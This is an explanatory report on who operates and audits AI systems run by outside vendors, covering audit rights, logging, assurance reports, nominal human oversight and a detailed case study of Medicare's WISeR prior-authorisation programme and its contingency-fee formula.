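# AI systems run by outside vendors and the audit access their customers get

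## Who runs an AI system once it is in use, and who oversees it?

Organisations that rely on artificial intelligence (AI) often do not run it themselves. An insurer or a government agency, for example, buys a service from an outside company, which may in turn rent a model trained by another company. The buyer receives a result, such as a risk score or a recommendation to refuse a claim, but most of the evidence of how it was produced is on other companies' computers. How much of that evidence the buyer, a regulator or a court can get depends on their audit rights, which are rights under a contract or a law to inspect records, premises, systems or staff, or to have someone else do so.

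Four roles recur in these arrangements. The developer builds the AI model or system. The operator is an outside company that runs the system day to day for the customer; contracts often call it the vendor or the contractor. The customer buys the service and relies on its results. The overseeing body is responsible for checking the operator and may be the customer, a board, a regulator, a state auditor or a court. A person affected by the results, such as a patient or job applicant, holds none of these roles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls that person the recipient, who experiences what the system does but has no part in producing it.

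The legal meaning of "deployer" is not settled. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company between the two, which adapts a model to a particular purpose. A duty on "the deployer" can therefore fall on the operator or the customer, depending on which definition the text uses.

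One organisation can also hold two roles. OpenAI sells direct access to models that it built, which makes it both developer and operator. A public agency that hires a company to screen applications is the customer, and it is usually also the first body that has to check the company's work. As the customer, the agency can write its own audit rights into the contract, but a bad finding about the operator also reflects badly on the agency's decision to hire the company.

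### One request, followed through the chain

Suppose a health insurer hires a company, the operator, to screen requests for treatment. A clinic requests approval for a spinal operation and attaches the patient's notes. The operator's software adds instructions to the notes, such as the coverage rules and the format for the answer. It sends the combined text, called the prompt, to a language model on a hosting platform, a cloud service that runs a developer's model on its own machines and sells access to it. The model returns a draft finding. The operator's staff or software turn the draft into a recommendation, and the insurer sends the patient a letter.

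The operator has the full prompt because it wrote most of it. The hosting platform receives the prompt and may store it temporarily. The insurer can get the clinic's notes but will not see the instructions around them unless it asks. The developer may never see any of the text.

The developer knows what changed between model versions, while the operator decides which version to use and when to switch. Knowing the exact version is not enough to reconstruct a decision months later, because the result also depends on the instructions and any tools the model could call. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), an auditor needs to know who changed which setting, on which model version, with whose approval and for which client.

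*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) surveyed 47 software platforms, 27 of them for running AI agents or serving models. By default, none recorded a fingerprint of the full configuration, which is a code that changes if anything in the configuration changes. Sixteen of the 27 gave each configuration a fixed version number. This is useful, but an auditor who relies on the number has to trust that the platform has not changed the configuration behind it. Fourteen of the 27 kept no record of anyone approving a new configuration before it went live.

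The hosting platform may keep a log of the system's inputs and outputs to detect misuse, and the operator may keep another. Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises account holders on Bedrock, its hosting platform, to switch on a log that collects the inputs and outputs of their model calls. In this example the operator holds the account, so the insurer's ability to check those calls may depend on whether the operator has switched on the log.

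The decision is formally the insurer's, and the insurer's name is on the letter, so complaints go to the insurer or to a regulator. Both hold few of the records.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh named this problem the "accountability horizon" in 2023. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains the term as meaning that companies see little of the chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users know how they will use the models but may not know how the models fail.

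Companies further down the supply chain may not learn of a risk for several reasons. The company that created it may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know that it exists. The risk may also come from the way the parts interact, and appear only once the assembled system is in use. A right to see documents can help when a company is withholding information, but not in the other two cases, because nobody has documented the risk. Finding those risks requires testing the system as it runs.

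### Three ways to set up the service

In the simplest arrangement, the customer rents a model from a hosting platform and does the rest itself. On AWS's hosting platform, Bedrock, the Bedrock team owns a separate account for each model developer in each region and copies the developer's software into it, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The developer cannot access that account, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or outputs. Microsoft similarly hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud, Azure, and does not make prompts or outputs available to OpenAI.

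The company that owns a cloud does not always operate the models that run on it. Anthropic's Claude models run on Azure, and customers pay for them through their Azure bill, but according to Microsoft, Anthropic operates them and processes the data. A customer that uses both Claude and models that Microsoft operates on Azure therefore has two operators to question.

The company that holds the logs can change while the model stays the same. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026) reported that users of this model had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* set out the same sharing rule. Under the current version, AWS keeps the material for up to 30 days and may review it, and Anthropic does not receive it. An oversight body relying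 on a June map of the data flows would ask Anthropic for logs that AWS now holds.

A developer that sells directly to customers may also keep logs for only a limited time. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days, with exceptions, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Customers have good privacy reasons to want this. But if a complaint arrives two months after the decision, the developer's copy will normally be gone, and the only remaining record will be whatever the operator or the customer chose to keep.

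An integrator builds an application on other companies' models and data, and runs it for the customer. The customer signs one contract, but the law firm Loeb & Loeb warns in *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* against assuming that the integrator is responsible for all the models and data underneath. An integrator may vouch for its own tool but decline to promise that the underlying model complies with the law, and it may disclaim errors the model produces. The customer's audit rights frequently extend only to the integrator.

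The usual legal remedy is a flow-down clause, which obliges a contractor to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. But the suppliers have to agree, and according to Loeb & Loeb, integrators often cannot pass strict audit duties on to the companies that provide the models. The firm advises settling, at a minimum, for a promise of good-faith efforts to enforce audit rights against subcontractors, or for whatever reports the model providers make available.

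Customers mostly get assurance reports. An outside auditor examines a supplier once, and the supplier shows the report to many customers in place of separate inspections. The best-known type is the SOC 2 report, which covers areas such as security, availability and privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains a description of the supplier's system, a statement by its management and an accountant's opinion. Some of these opinions cover only whether the supplier's controls are well designed, while others also cover whether they worked.

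A supplier's SOC 2 report can exclude its subcontractors' controls. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that under the "carve-out" method, the report names the subcontractor but the auditor's opinion does not cover its controls. The audit firm Schellman writes that most of its clients choose this method because their subcontractors have their own reports. That is reasonable, but an integrator's customer may then need a separate report for each company in the chain.

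In the third arrangement, the operator takes over a whole decision process. It receives the cases, runs the AI, employs the people who review the output, and issues the decision or hands it over nearly finished. One example is Medicare's WISeR programme, in which companies use AI to review requests for treatment under the United States' public health insurance for older and disabled people. The customer gives up the work as well as the software, so its own staff may in time forget how to do it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) addressed this danger in a 2011 policy letter to American agencies, writing that a contractor should not do a job if its involvement would be so extensive as to "effectively preempt" the officials' own decision.

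These arrangements can also combine. An operator of the third kind may use an integrator's application, which may call a model on a hosting platform. Each layer adds a contract between the overseeing body and the model.

### Four checks that go by the name of audit

A customer with "audit rights" may have much less than the phrase suggests, because people, including researchers, use "audit" for quite different activities. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 publications on audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it, and counted more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities that the audits were meant to assess. Fewer than half of the publications used the word "auditor", and those that did often left out who the auditor was or what qualifications the job required.

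For customers of outside operators, four kinds of check matter most:

| Check | What the auditor looks at | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Invoices, case counts, the calculation of the fee | Whether the work was any good |
| Data security | Storage, access controls, handling of breaches | Whether the results are right |
| Behaviour of the system | Outputs for many chosen inputs | What staff did with the output in a given case |
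| Individual decisions | The case file, the AI's output, the reviewer's reasons | How the system treats cases outside the sample |

A right to one kind of audit access gives no right to the others. A clause that lets a customer see the operator's invoices does not require the operator to run test cases, and permission to inspect the server room does not include a right to learn why a particular patient was refused. Loeb & Loeb say that customers routinely seek audit rights to make sure their data is secure. A customer that obtains all of those rights may still have no way to find out how often the system is wrong.

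Tests of behaviour come from an older method for detecting discrimination, described in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025). Researchers send in two closely matched testers who differ in one respect and compare how each is treated. When the subject is an algorithm, the testers can be real or simulated users. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) divides audits more finely, into separate audits of the system's reliability, how people act on its output, and its resistance to attack.

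*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes narrow audits, which examine only a system's behaviour and can in principle go ahead without the provider's cooperation, from broad audits, which examine the organisation behind the system and need that cooperation. Outsiders can run a narrow audit of a chatbot on a public website. But they have no lawful way to submit invented patients to a system that screens an insurer's cases, so even a narrow audit of that system needs permission from the operator or the insurer.

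Who has access appears to shape the research too. Only about a quarter of the publications that Davis and colleagues reviewed discuss outside vendors' involvement, and nearly three quarters describe internal audits. The reviewers suggest that insiders play such a large part because they already have access.

### When oversight is only nominal

Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but the overseer could not change what the operator does. An overseer needs information, time, skill and power, and lacking any one of them is enough to make oversight nominal. Power is of little use to a board that does not know when to use it, and a well-informed expert with two minutes per case will mostly accept the system's output.

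All four appear in the OFPP letter, although it was about contractors in general. It told agencies to keep enough trained staff to make "independent and informed evaluations" of a contractor's work and to approve or reject it. Agencies also had to consider whether time constraints would limit their control. If so, the letter said, they might be able to keep control only by doing the work in-house.

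The AI Act sets similar requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and the organisation using it must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and access to public benefits, an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The paper argues that, until then, only a contract can settle whether the human safeguard is real.

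A human somewhere in the process does not settle it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person who merely rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even if no decision can leave the building without that person's signature. The four tests are therefore more useful when they come with something to measure, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes indicators that fit them well:

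- For information, check the decision records for missing fields.
- For time, compare how long reviews take with how long reviewers have, and look at the queue.
- For skill, plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches without help from the machine.
- For power, hold drills and time how long it takes to stop the system.

The paper adds that a reviewer who never overrules a system that makes errors is not reviewing its decisions. With an error rate of 5 per cent, for example, 1,000 cases contain about 50 errors, and a reviewer who overturned none of them let all 50 through. Overturning 50 cases would not prove that the errors were caught, however, since the reviewer may have picked the wrong cases.

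Skill alone offers limited protection against deferring too readily to AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 trained clinicians did a familiar kind of task, looking for torn knee ligaments on scans, with and without AI. When they used AI, 45.5 per cent of their errors came from automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

Power is the test that a contract can most easily seem to meet. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes the authority to intervene from whether intervening is feasible, given the cost, effort and delay. An agency may have the right to end a contract but be unable to do so because nobody else could take over the cases immediately. Similarly, a reviewer who can overturn individual decisions but can't change how the operator handles future cases can keep correcting errors without making them less common.

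*Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists several contract terms that give the customer leverage. A "kill switch" lets the customer suspend the system at once, even if the vendor disagrees. In "shadow mode", the system runs alongside the existing process without affecting live decisions until the customer has seen how it performs. Commitments to keep audit logs and give notice of material changes to the model help the customer stay informed about the system. The time and skill needed for oversight are harder to secure in the vendor's contract, because the customer has to find and pay for its own reviewers.

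## How does oversight work when an operator decides cases for a public agency?

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the public agency that runs Medicare, has handed a whole decision process to outside companies in its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme. Since January 2026, six companies, one in each of Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, have used AI to review requests for selected treatments. They earn a share of the spending they prevent. CMS plans to run the test until the end of 2031.

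In its first year, the programme covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation, or have their bill reviewed afterwards. Private insurers use prior authorisation widely, but traditional Medicare has required it for only a few services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025), WISeR is one of the largest expansions of the practice in traditional Medicare's history.

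Courthouse News lists the operators as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. Other companies can also be involved in an operator's work. A consortium of four companies, including the data company Palantir, runs Zyter's work in Arizona, according to *New Report*, a post in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against WISeR.

### From request to appeal

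Private insurers called Medicare administrative contractors process and pay Medicare's claims, each in its own region. WISeR puts another company between the doctor and this claims contractor. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) and CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a case can go through six steps:

1. **Request.** The doctor's office sends the request and the patient's records to the WISeR company, or to the claims contractor, which forwards them.
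2. **AI-supported review.** The company uses software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. The software may approve a request without a clinician's review. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.
3. **Clinician's review.** A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal before the company issues it.
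4. **Resubmission.** The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, and can ask to discuss it with a specialist at the company.
5. **Claim.** An approval is valid for 120 days, and the contractor then pays the claim if it is in order. After a refusal, the doctor may still provide the treatment, but the contractor will deny the claim.
6. **Appeal.** The denied claim can go through Medicare's ordinary appeals process, and the company must supply its documents.

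The clinicians in the third step work for the companies, according to CMS's fact sheet for doctors. They are therefore an internal safeguard, and CMS still needs some way to check their work.

Nobody can appeal until the contractor denies a claim, so the provider must give the treatment before knowing who will pay for it, and the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. Many patients will probably not risk having to pay for an expensive operation themselves. If so, appeals will test only a small and unusual share of the refusals, and a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that the contractors decide correctly.

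Doctors can also skip the request, treat the patient and send the bill. The contractor then holds the claim while the company asks for the records, which the doctor has 45 days to send. The company decides within three days of receiving everything and sends the contractor its conclusion and a log of the review, which the contractor keeps for audits. Starting in July 2026, doctors who have made at least 10 requests, with at least 90 per cent approved, can earn an exemption from both routes.

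A company can dismiss a request before anyone considers the medical question, for example because the patient's Medicare number is invalid or the same request is already pending. The patient still waits, and an overseer who looks only at refusals would miss the delay.

### Who makes the decision?

The claims contractors still formally approve or deny each claim. Whether they still make the decisions in practice became a legal question in December 2025. Four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the CMS notice that set up WISeR was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can vote to cancel them. CMS had not sent the notice to Congress.

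GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), a decision of 12 May, found that CMS's notice about WISeR was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders' rights, so GAO had to consider what WISeR changed for doctors and patients. The Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent department, argued that the notice was only guidance, that its voluntary models affect only the rights of those who choose to take part, and that Medicare's coverage rules stayed the same.

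GAO answered that changing who decides can affect people's rights even when the criteria stay the same. It relied on a 1982 case in which the department told home health agencies that had been able to claim payment directly from it to use contractors instead. A federal appeals court held that this substantially affected the agencies' rights. GAO found that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the claims contractors to the companies, because the contractors must follow the companies' findings. It also found that doctors had little choice about taking part, since they could either ask for approval first or face a review of the bill. Such reviews had previously been done for only a small share of claims.

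GAO found that authority had passed from the claims contractors, which are also private companies, to businesses with different tools and a different way of earning money. CMS pays the contractors for what a review costs them, while the WISeR companies earn more when fewer claims get paid. GAO thought this difference and the use of AI could change which claims succeed, but it called the actual effects unclear. The Act applies before a rule takes effect, so GAO had to judge what might happen. Its decision is good evidence of who holds the authority, but it does not establish that the companies have used that authority badly.

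The claims contractor handles every bill and has years of experience with Medicare's coverage rules, but it must follow the company's refusal when it processes a claim, even if it believes the refusal is wrong. It can reverse the result only if somebody appeals, because CMS leaves claims appeals to the contractors.

GAO's decision allowed Congress to seek repeal through a resolution under the Act, which could reach a Senate vote without the risk of a filibuster, as the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains. On 19 May, Representatives Greg Landsman and Suzan DelBene introduced a repeal resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.J. Res. 187* (2026). On 16 July the Senate refused, by 50 votes to 46, to take up its own version, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). No Republican voted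 to proceed and no Democrat voted against. In September, Republicans on a House committee voted down DelBene's attempt to obtain more WISeR documents, according to an article excerpted in Drudge Retort's *Trump Admin Using AI to Deny Medical Care for Seniors*.

As of December 2026 the programme continues, and the companies are in the first year of three-year agreements. Through a lawsuit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained a June 2025 CMS planning document that lists services CMS could add later. EFF says they include air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans, for which a late answer could do more harm.

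### What CMS may check, and what it can do

The companies must report data on their decisions to CMS and confirm every year that they comply with the rules. CMS said the data could include the numbers of approvals and refusals, the time each decision took, and how often a company reversed its own refusal after a resubmission. Doctors and patients also describe their experience in surveys, although CMS may leave it to the companies to run them.

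CMS may also audit a company comprehensively each year and run smaller, targeted audits when needed. Some audits check whether decisions followed Medicare's coverage rules, and a high rate of improper decisions lowers the company's quality score. The companies must also cooperate with an independent evaluation of the programme, which may include interviews and site visits.

These rights are broader than those of most customers. They cover data security and individual decisions, and CMS calculates the fees itself. But the monitoring plan in the request for applications does not mention testing the software's behaviour, for instance with matched pairs of invented patients, though CMS could perhaps use its right to audit compliance to do this. The plan measures accuracy through the decisions the companies issue, which both software and staff have shaped. If an audit finds many wrong refusals,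 CMS will still have to find out whether the software misread the records or the clinicians approved its mistakes too easily.

If a company performs badly, CMS can require training or a corrective action plan, withhold or deny payments, or end the company's participation. According to CMS's summary of the payment method, late or inaccurate decisions can also reduce what a company earns. Low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to EFF, which cites the programme's data reporting guide.

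Most of these powers are optional. CMS "may" audit every year, so the rules alone do not establish that it has done so.

### What the records reveal about the first months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the programme. It released about 1,000 pages in September with Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026), and over 800 more in October with Cohen and Guariglia's *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026). EFF says the records include the companies' agreements with CMS, status reports from the claims contractors, and doctors' answers to a feedback survey.

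In January, two companies missed the 72-hour deadline for answering many requests, according to EFF. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report.

It can be hard to tell who caused a delay. Each request needs a tracking number, which the contractor gets from Medicare's claims system after the company sends it the details. CMS warns that this can take 24 to 36 hours, up to half of the three days allowed for a decision. One respondent to the survey about Innovaccer's work in Ohio reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number. The company, the contractor or the claims system could have been at fault, and an overseer would need records from all three to find out which.

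About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it would start with software that lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested. According to EFF, it blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and a lack of time to test the system with doctors. It would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Innovaccer wrote that this was "the only path available", since CMS had decided not to postpone the launch. Some features were still unfinished in April.

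Automatic approval was probably the least harmful choice for patients, and Innovaccer gave up possible income by choosing it, because the companies earn nothing from approvals. But it let requests through without the review that the programme was supposed to provide. Approvals from that period therefore can't be used to measure the AI's accuracy, and including them would distort any comparison of Ohio's approval rate with another state's.

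The automatic approvals ended within the first half of the year. Innovaccer reported in mid-2026 slides for Ohio's doctors, included in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), that in the programme's first phase it had adjusted its AI to find specific information in patients' charts and begun to issue both approvals and refusals. Its online portal for doctors came in a later phase. The company was receiving 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails every weekday, far more than it had projected, and 70 per cent of them were requests for a status update.

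Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, according to EFF. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that a Washington contractor had approved 47 per cent of the requests it had decided by 30 March. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62 per cent of requests were approved at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

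These rates are low compared with the 90 per cent a doctor needs for an exemption, but a low rate can have several causes. The companies may have been too strict, doctors may have sent incomplete records while they learned a new process, or many of the treatments may have failed Medicare's criteria, as CMS expected when it chose the services. A company can also refuse a request for technical errors. The number of patients who went without treatment may be lower than the 20,000 refusals, because a doctor can resubmit the same request and win approval. To find out how many refusals were wrong, somebody would have to reread a sample of the files.

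### The letters, the replies and the agency's defence

CMS responded to the problems within the first three months by writing to at least four of the six operators, asking for information or for a corrective action plan, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. According to EFF, the letters concerned late answers, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. A corrective action plan responds to a violation, but a request for information is only a question, so the number of letters does not mean that CMS found violations at four companies.

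The best-documented case is Virtix, the WISeR program's operator in Washington. CMS required a corrective action plan from Virtix after finding that it had missed the 72-hour limit for both requests and reviews of bills, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reported that this happened about six months after the program launched.

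An overseer can find all of these failings without looking at the AI. Timestamps show lateness, users complain about a broken portal, and doctors notice when nobody answers the phone. The letters are good evidence that CMS was watching the companies and was willing to intervene, but they do not show whether it examined how the software reads a patient's records or how often the software is wrong.

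A spokesperson for Cohere Health, the operator in Texas, told Medscape Medical News that its AI is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", and that board-certified clinicians review more complex cases within three days, according to an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). The process described fits CMS's rules, which allow software to approve requests but require a clinician for refusals.

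It is unclear how much the software influences the clinicians who review requests. If the software approves every request it finds acceptable, the clinicians receive only those it did not approve. They may take that as a sign that something is wrong with a request, even if the software has not recommended refusing it. A sensible audit would give clinicians some requests the software could have approved, without telling them which, and count how many they refuse.

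Virtix did not respond when the media organisation More Perfect Union asked it for comment on an investigation, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to*.

In defence of WISeR, CMS states on its website that appropriately licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, as quoted in Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency commits to timeliness, accuracy and transparency, and to corrective action where needed. It also maintains that the programme does not change what Medicare covers, so a treatment that met the criteria before should still meet them.

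The agency can also cite an evaluation of Medicare's earlier prior authorisation programme for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys. According to CMS, the evaluation found no adverse effect on quality of care or access to it, measured by emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths. This finding supports prior authorisation, but it is weaker support for WISeR, because the claims contractors who reviewed requests under Medicare's older schemes did not earn a share of the savings.

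### What is known about harm to patients

Doctors have reported that patients suffered while they waited for approval. In the Ohio survey, one doctor described patients phoning in tears because their pain treatment was on hold, and another had watched three patients cry at the bedside while waiting for an answer about a spinal procedure, according to EFF. In Washington, a urology resident told Jessica Fu of the Seattle Times that several patients with overactive bladders had been refused nerve stimulation (*Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). Michael Edgerly, a veteran there who could not walk because of back pain, was refused a steroid injection and waited another four weeks for approval, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

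These accounts are credible evidence that some people spent weeks in pain that an earlier approval might have spared them. They cannot show how many people this happened to, because doctors with bad experiences have more reason to answer a survey or speak to a reporter. They also do not separate the effects of the AI from those of unfinished portals, missing staff or the approval requirement itself.

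CMS's letters do not settle whether the refusals were appropriate either. A missed deadline breaks the rules whether or not the patient was harmed, and a company could meet every deadline while refusing treatment that patients needed. The published counts of refusals do not separate appropriate from inappropriate ones, although HEALTH CARE un-covered writes that the released documents reveal thousands of inappropriate denials.

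Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University have produced the best measure so far of the programme's overall effect. Their research letter in the medical journal JAMA compared the six states with other states and found that use of the targeted services had fallen by about 20 per cent, TechTarget reported. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent between January and June. Services that did not need approval showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. However, the researchers could not tell whether patients had lost wasteful treatment or care they needed.

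CMS plans to watch for signs of harm in hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths and the use of alternative treatments, including new prescriptions for pain medicine. These data could reveal serious harm across a state, but may miss a patient who spends six weeks in pain at home. Finding that patient would require following up with people whose requests were refused or delayed, and having doctors with no stake in the outcome review their files.

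### Is the oversight nominal?

CMS does not do equally well on the four tests of nominal oversight.

CMS had good information about delays. Besides the companies' own data, it received regular status reports from the claims contractors, a source the operators did not control. It also knew before the launch that Innovaccer's software was unfinished.

CMS's information about the AI is harder to judge. The data CMS named in its request for applications does not include what the software suggested before a clinician looked at the file. Without those suggestions, CMS cannot calculate how often clinicians disagree with the software, and a very low rate is one of the simplest signs of rubber-stamping. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy, bias or tendency to invent facts, but its list of the released documents includes none. Such tests may exist, because CMS was still handing over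 records when EFF published the first batch.

CMS launched WISeR about six months after announcing it, although doctors and Innovaccer warned that this was too little time. The time available for individual cases is also uncertain. CMS measures how long a company takes to reach a decision, but a request can wait in a queue for most of three days, and a clinician can then spend two minutes reviewing it. Pressure to meet the deadline could shorten the review unless CMS also measures how long clinicians spend on each refusal.

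Medicare has long experience in judging whether treatments meet its coverage rules, and its claims contractors have clinical reviewers, so CMS has access to people who could recheck a sample of refusals. The records don't make clear whether it has comparable skill in testing AI. According to EFF, CMS has hired contractors to help implement, monitor and evaluate the programme, so outside firms also do part of the overseer's work.

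CMS has strong formal powers and has used some of them, so its oversight is more than nominal. It also has alternatives if a company fails. The claims contractors already handle prior authorisation for other services, and 66 companies applied to join WISeR. But a replacement would need secure connections to Medicare's systems and clinicians for each type of treatment, and each state has only one operator, so there is no second one to keep the work going in the meantime.

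The launch is the clearest case in which CMS had both the information and the power to act. It could have postponed the start in Ohio until Innovaccer had finished and tested its software, but it let the programme begin on schedule.

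## How are operators paid, and what do the fees reward?

Innovaccer, the WISeR operator in Ohio, earned nothing from the requests it approved automatically in the programme's first months. If CMS had paid a flat fee per request, the company would have earned the full fee for each of those approvals without reviewing anything. A fee can reward careless approvals or careless refusals, depending on what triggers payment, so an overseer should check how the operator is paid before deciding which errors to look for.

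### Common ways to charge

| Fee | How the operator can earn more | Records needed to check the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit of computing | Use longer prompts or run the model more often | A log of every model call, with its length and price |
| Per user | Sell more accounts, used or unused | A list of accounts and logins |
| Fixed fee | Spend less on the work | The contract and proof of delivery |
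| Cost reimbursement | Spend more, up to what the customer accepts | Payroll, timesheets and suppliers' invoices |
| Per completed task | Work faster, or count one case as several tasks | A list of cases and the definition of "completed" |
| Contingency fee | Produce more of the result that triggers payment | The outcome of every case, including later reversals |

Developers and hosting platforms usually charge for computing by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, having a model read a 20,000-token patient file costs 10 cents, and having it read the file three times costs 30 cents. Reading the file three times and comparing the answers may be good practice, so a higher bill does not prove the operator is padding it.

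An operator that pays for tokens but charges customers per decision has the opposite incentive. It saves money by shortening the prompt or switching to a cheaper model, and neither change appears on the customer's invoice. The customer needs the records of prompts and model versions to notice these changes.

Per-user fees suit software that the customer's own staff operate. With these fees, the seller earns the same whether the system is right or wrong, at least until the customer decides whether to renew. Unused accounts are the obvious thing to check for.

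With a fixed fee, the customer knows the cost in advance and the operator keeps whatever it does not spend. Suppose an insurer pays $100,000 a month for 5,000 reviews, or $20 each, and a clinician costs the operator $120 an hour. A ten-minute review costs the operator the full $20, while a two-minute review costs $4 and leaves $16. The same invoice is correct in both cases, so the insurer has to measure review times to tell them apart.

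Cost reimbursement removes the reward for rushing. Medicare pays its regular claims contractors this way, as Hanson noted in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care*, a November 2026 Newsweek article. They don't earn more by denying a claim or lose money by taking longer over it. But they have little reason to economise, and the customer has to check that the costs are real and reasonable.

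The effect of a fee per completed task depends heavily on how the contract defines "completed". If a customer-service conversation counts as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for a human, the operator also gets paid for customers who give up. For a system that screens treatment requests, the contract has to specify whether a resubmitted request counts as a new task. If it does, the operator can create paid work for itself by sending refusal letters that don't explain what was missing.

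A flat fee per decision is the same for an approval or a refusal, so it favours whichever is cheaper to make. When software may approve a request but only a clinician may refuse it, approval is cheaper.

Contracts can combine these fees, for example by adding a bonus to a fixed monthly payment. Companies in WISeR, however, receive only a percentage of the savings from their reviews, according to Mondaq's *CMS Releases FAQ Discussing New WISeR Model*.

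In its request for applications, CMS described paying a share of averted spending as a "novel payment approach" that it wanted to test in place of its traditional way of buying services. CMS had a reasonable case for this. Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can earn more by providing more, and CMS wanted somebody with a reason to look for treatments that should not go ahead. CMS owes a WISeR company nothing if it finds no such treatments.

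Days after CMS announced the WISeR model, Morgan Lewis listed contractor incentives among its complex issues in *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025). According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, physician groups and members of Congress have since raised concerns about patients' access to care, particularly because the companies' pay depends partly on how much care they refuse.

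### The WISeR formula

For each refusal that qualifies for payment, CMS calculates the fee in its participant guide as follows:

**payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

The regional benchmark is an estimate of what Medicare would have paid. CMS averages the claims it paid for the same service in the same state over the previous 12 months, after updating them to current prices and removing the patient's share. The average includes most other items the doctor billed on the same claim for the same day. A company that refuses an injection can therefore earn a percentage of the typical bill for the whole visit.

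The discount accounts for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway. CMS sets it for each service in each state at the percentage of claims that the regular contractors denied in 2025 as not medically necessary. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 per cent, depending on the company's performance that quarter.

CMS used a discount of 3 per cent as an example in its request for applications. Applied to an illustrative benchmark of $4,000, that discount leaves $3,880, and 25 per cent of that is $970.

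| Quality multiplier | Fee for one payable refusal |
|---|---|
| 100% | $970.00 |
| 95% | $921.50 |
| 90% | $873.00 |

An approval earns nothing, although the company still has to pay for the review.

When a doctor treats the patient first and then sends the bill, CMS bases the calculation on the amount Medicare would have paid on that bill instead of a regional average. The discount, the 25 per cent rate and the multiplier are the same.

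The rate is also the same for every service, so operators earn more for refusing expensive treatments. Skin substitutes are the extreme case. The health research organisation KFF found that Medicare's average spending on them rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. With a benchmark of $21,200 and a 3 per cent discount, an operator would earn about $5,140 for a single refusal.

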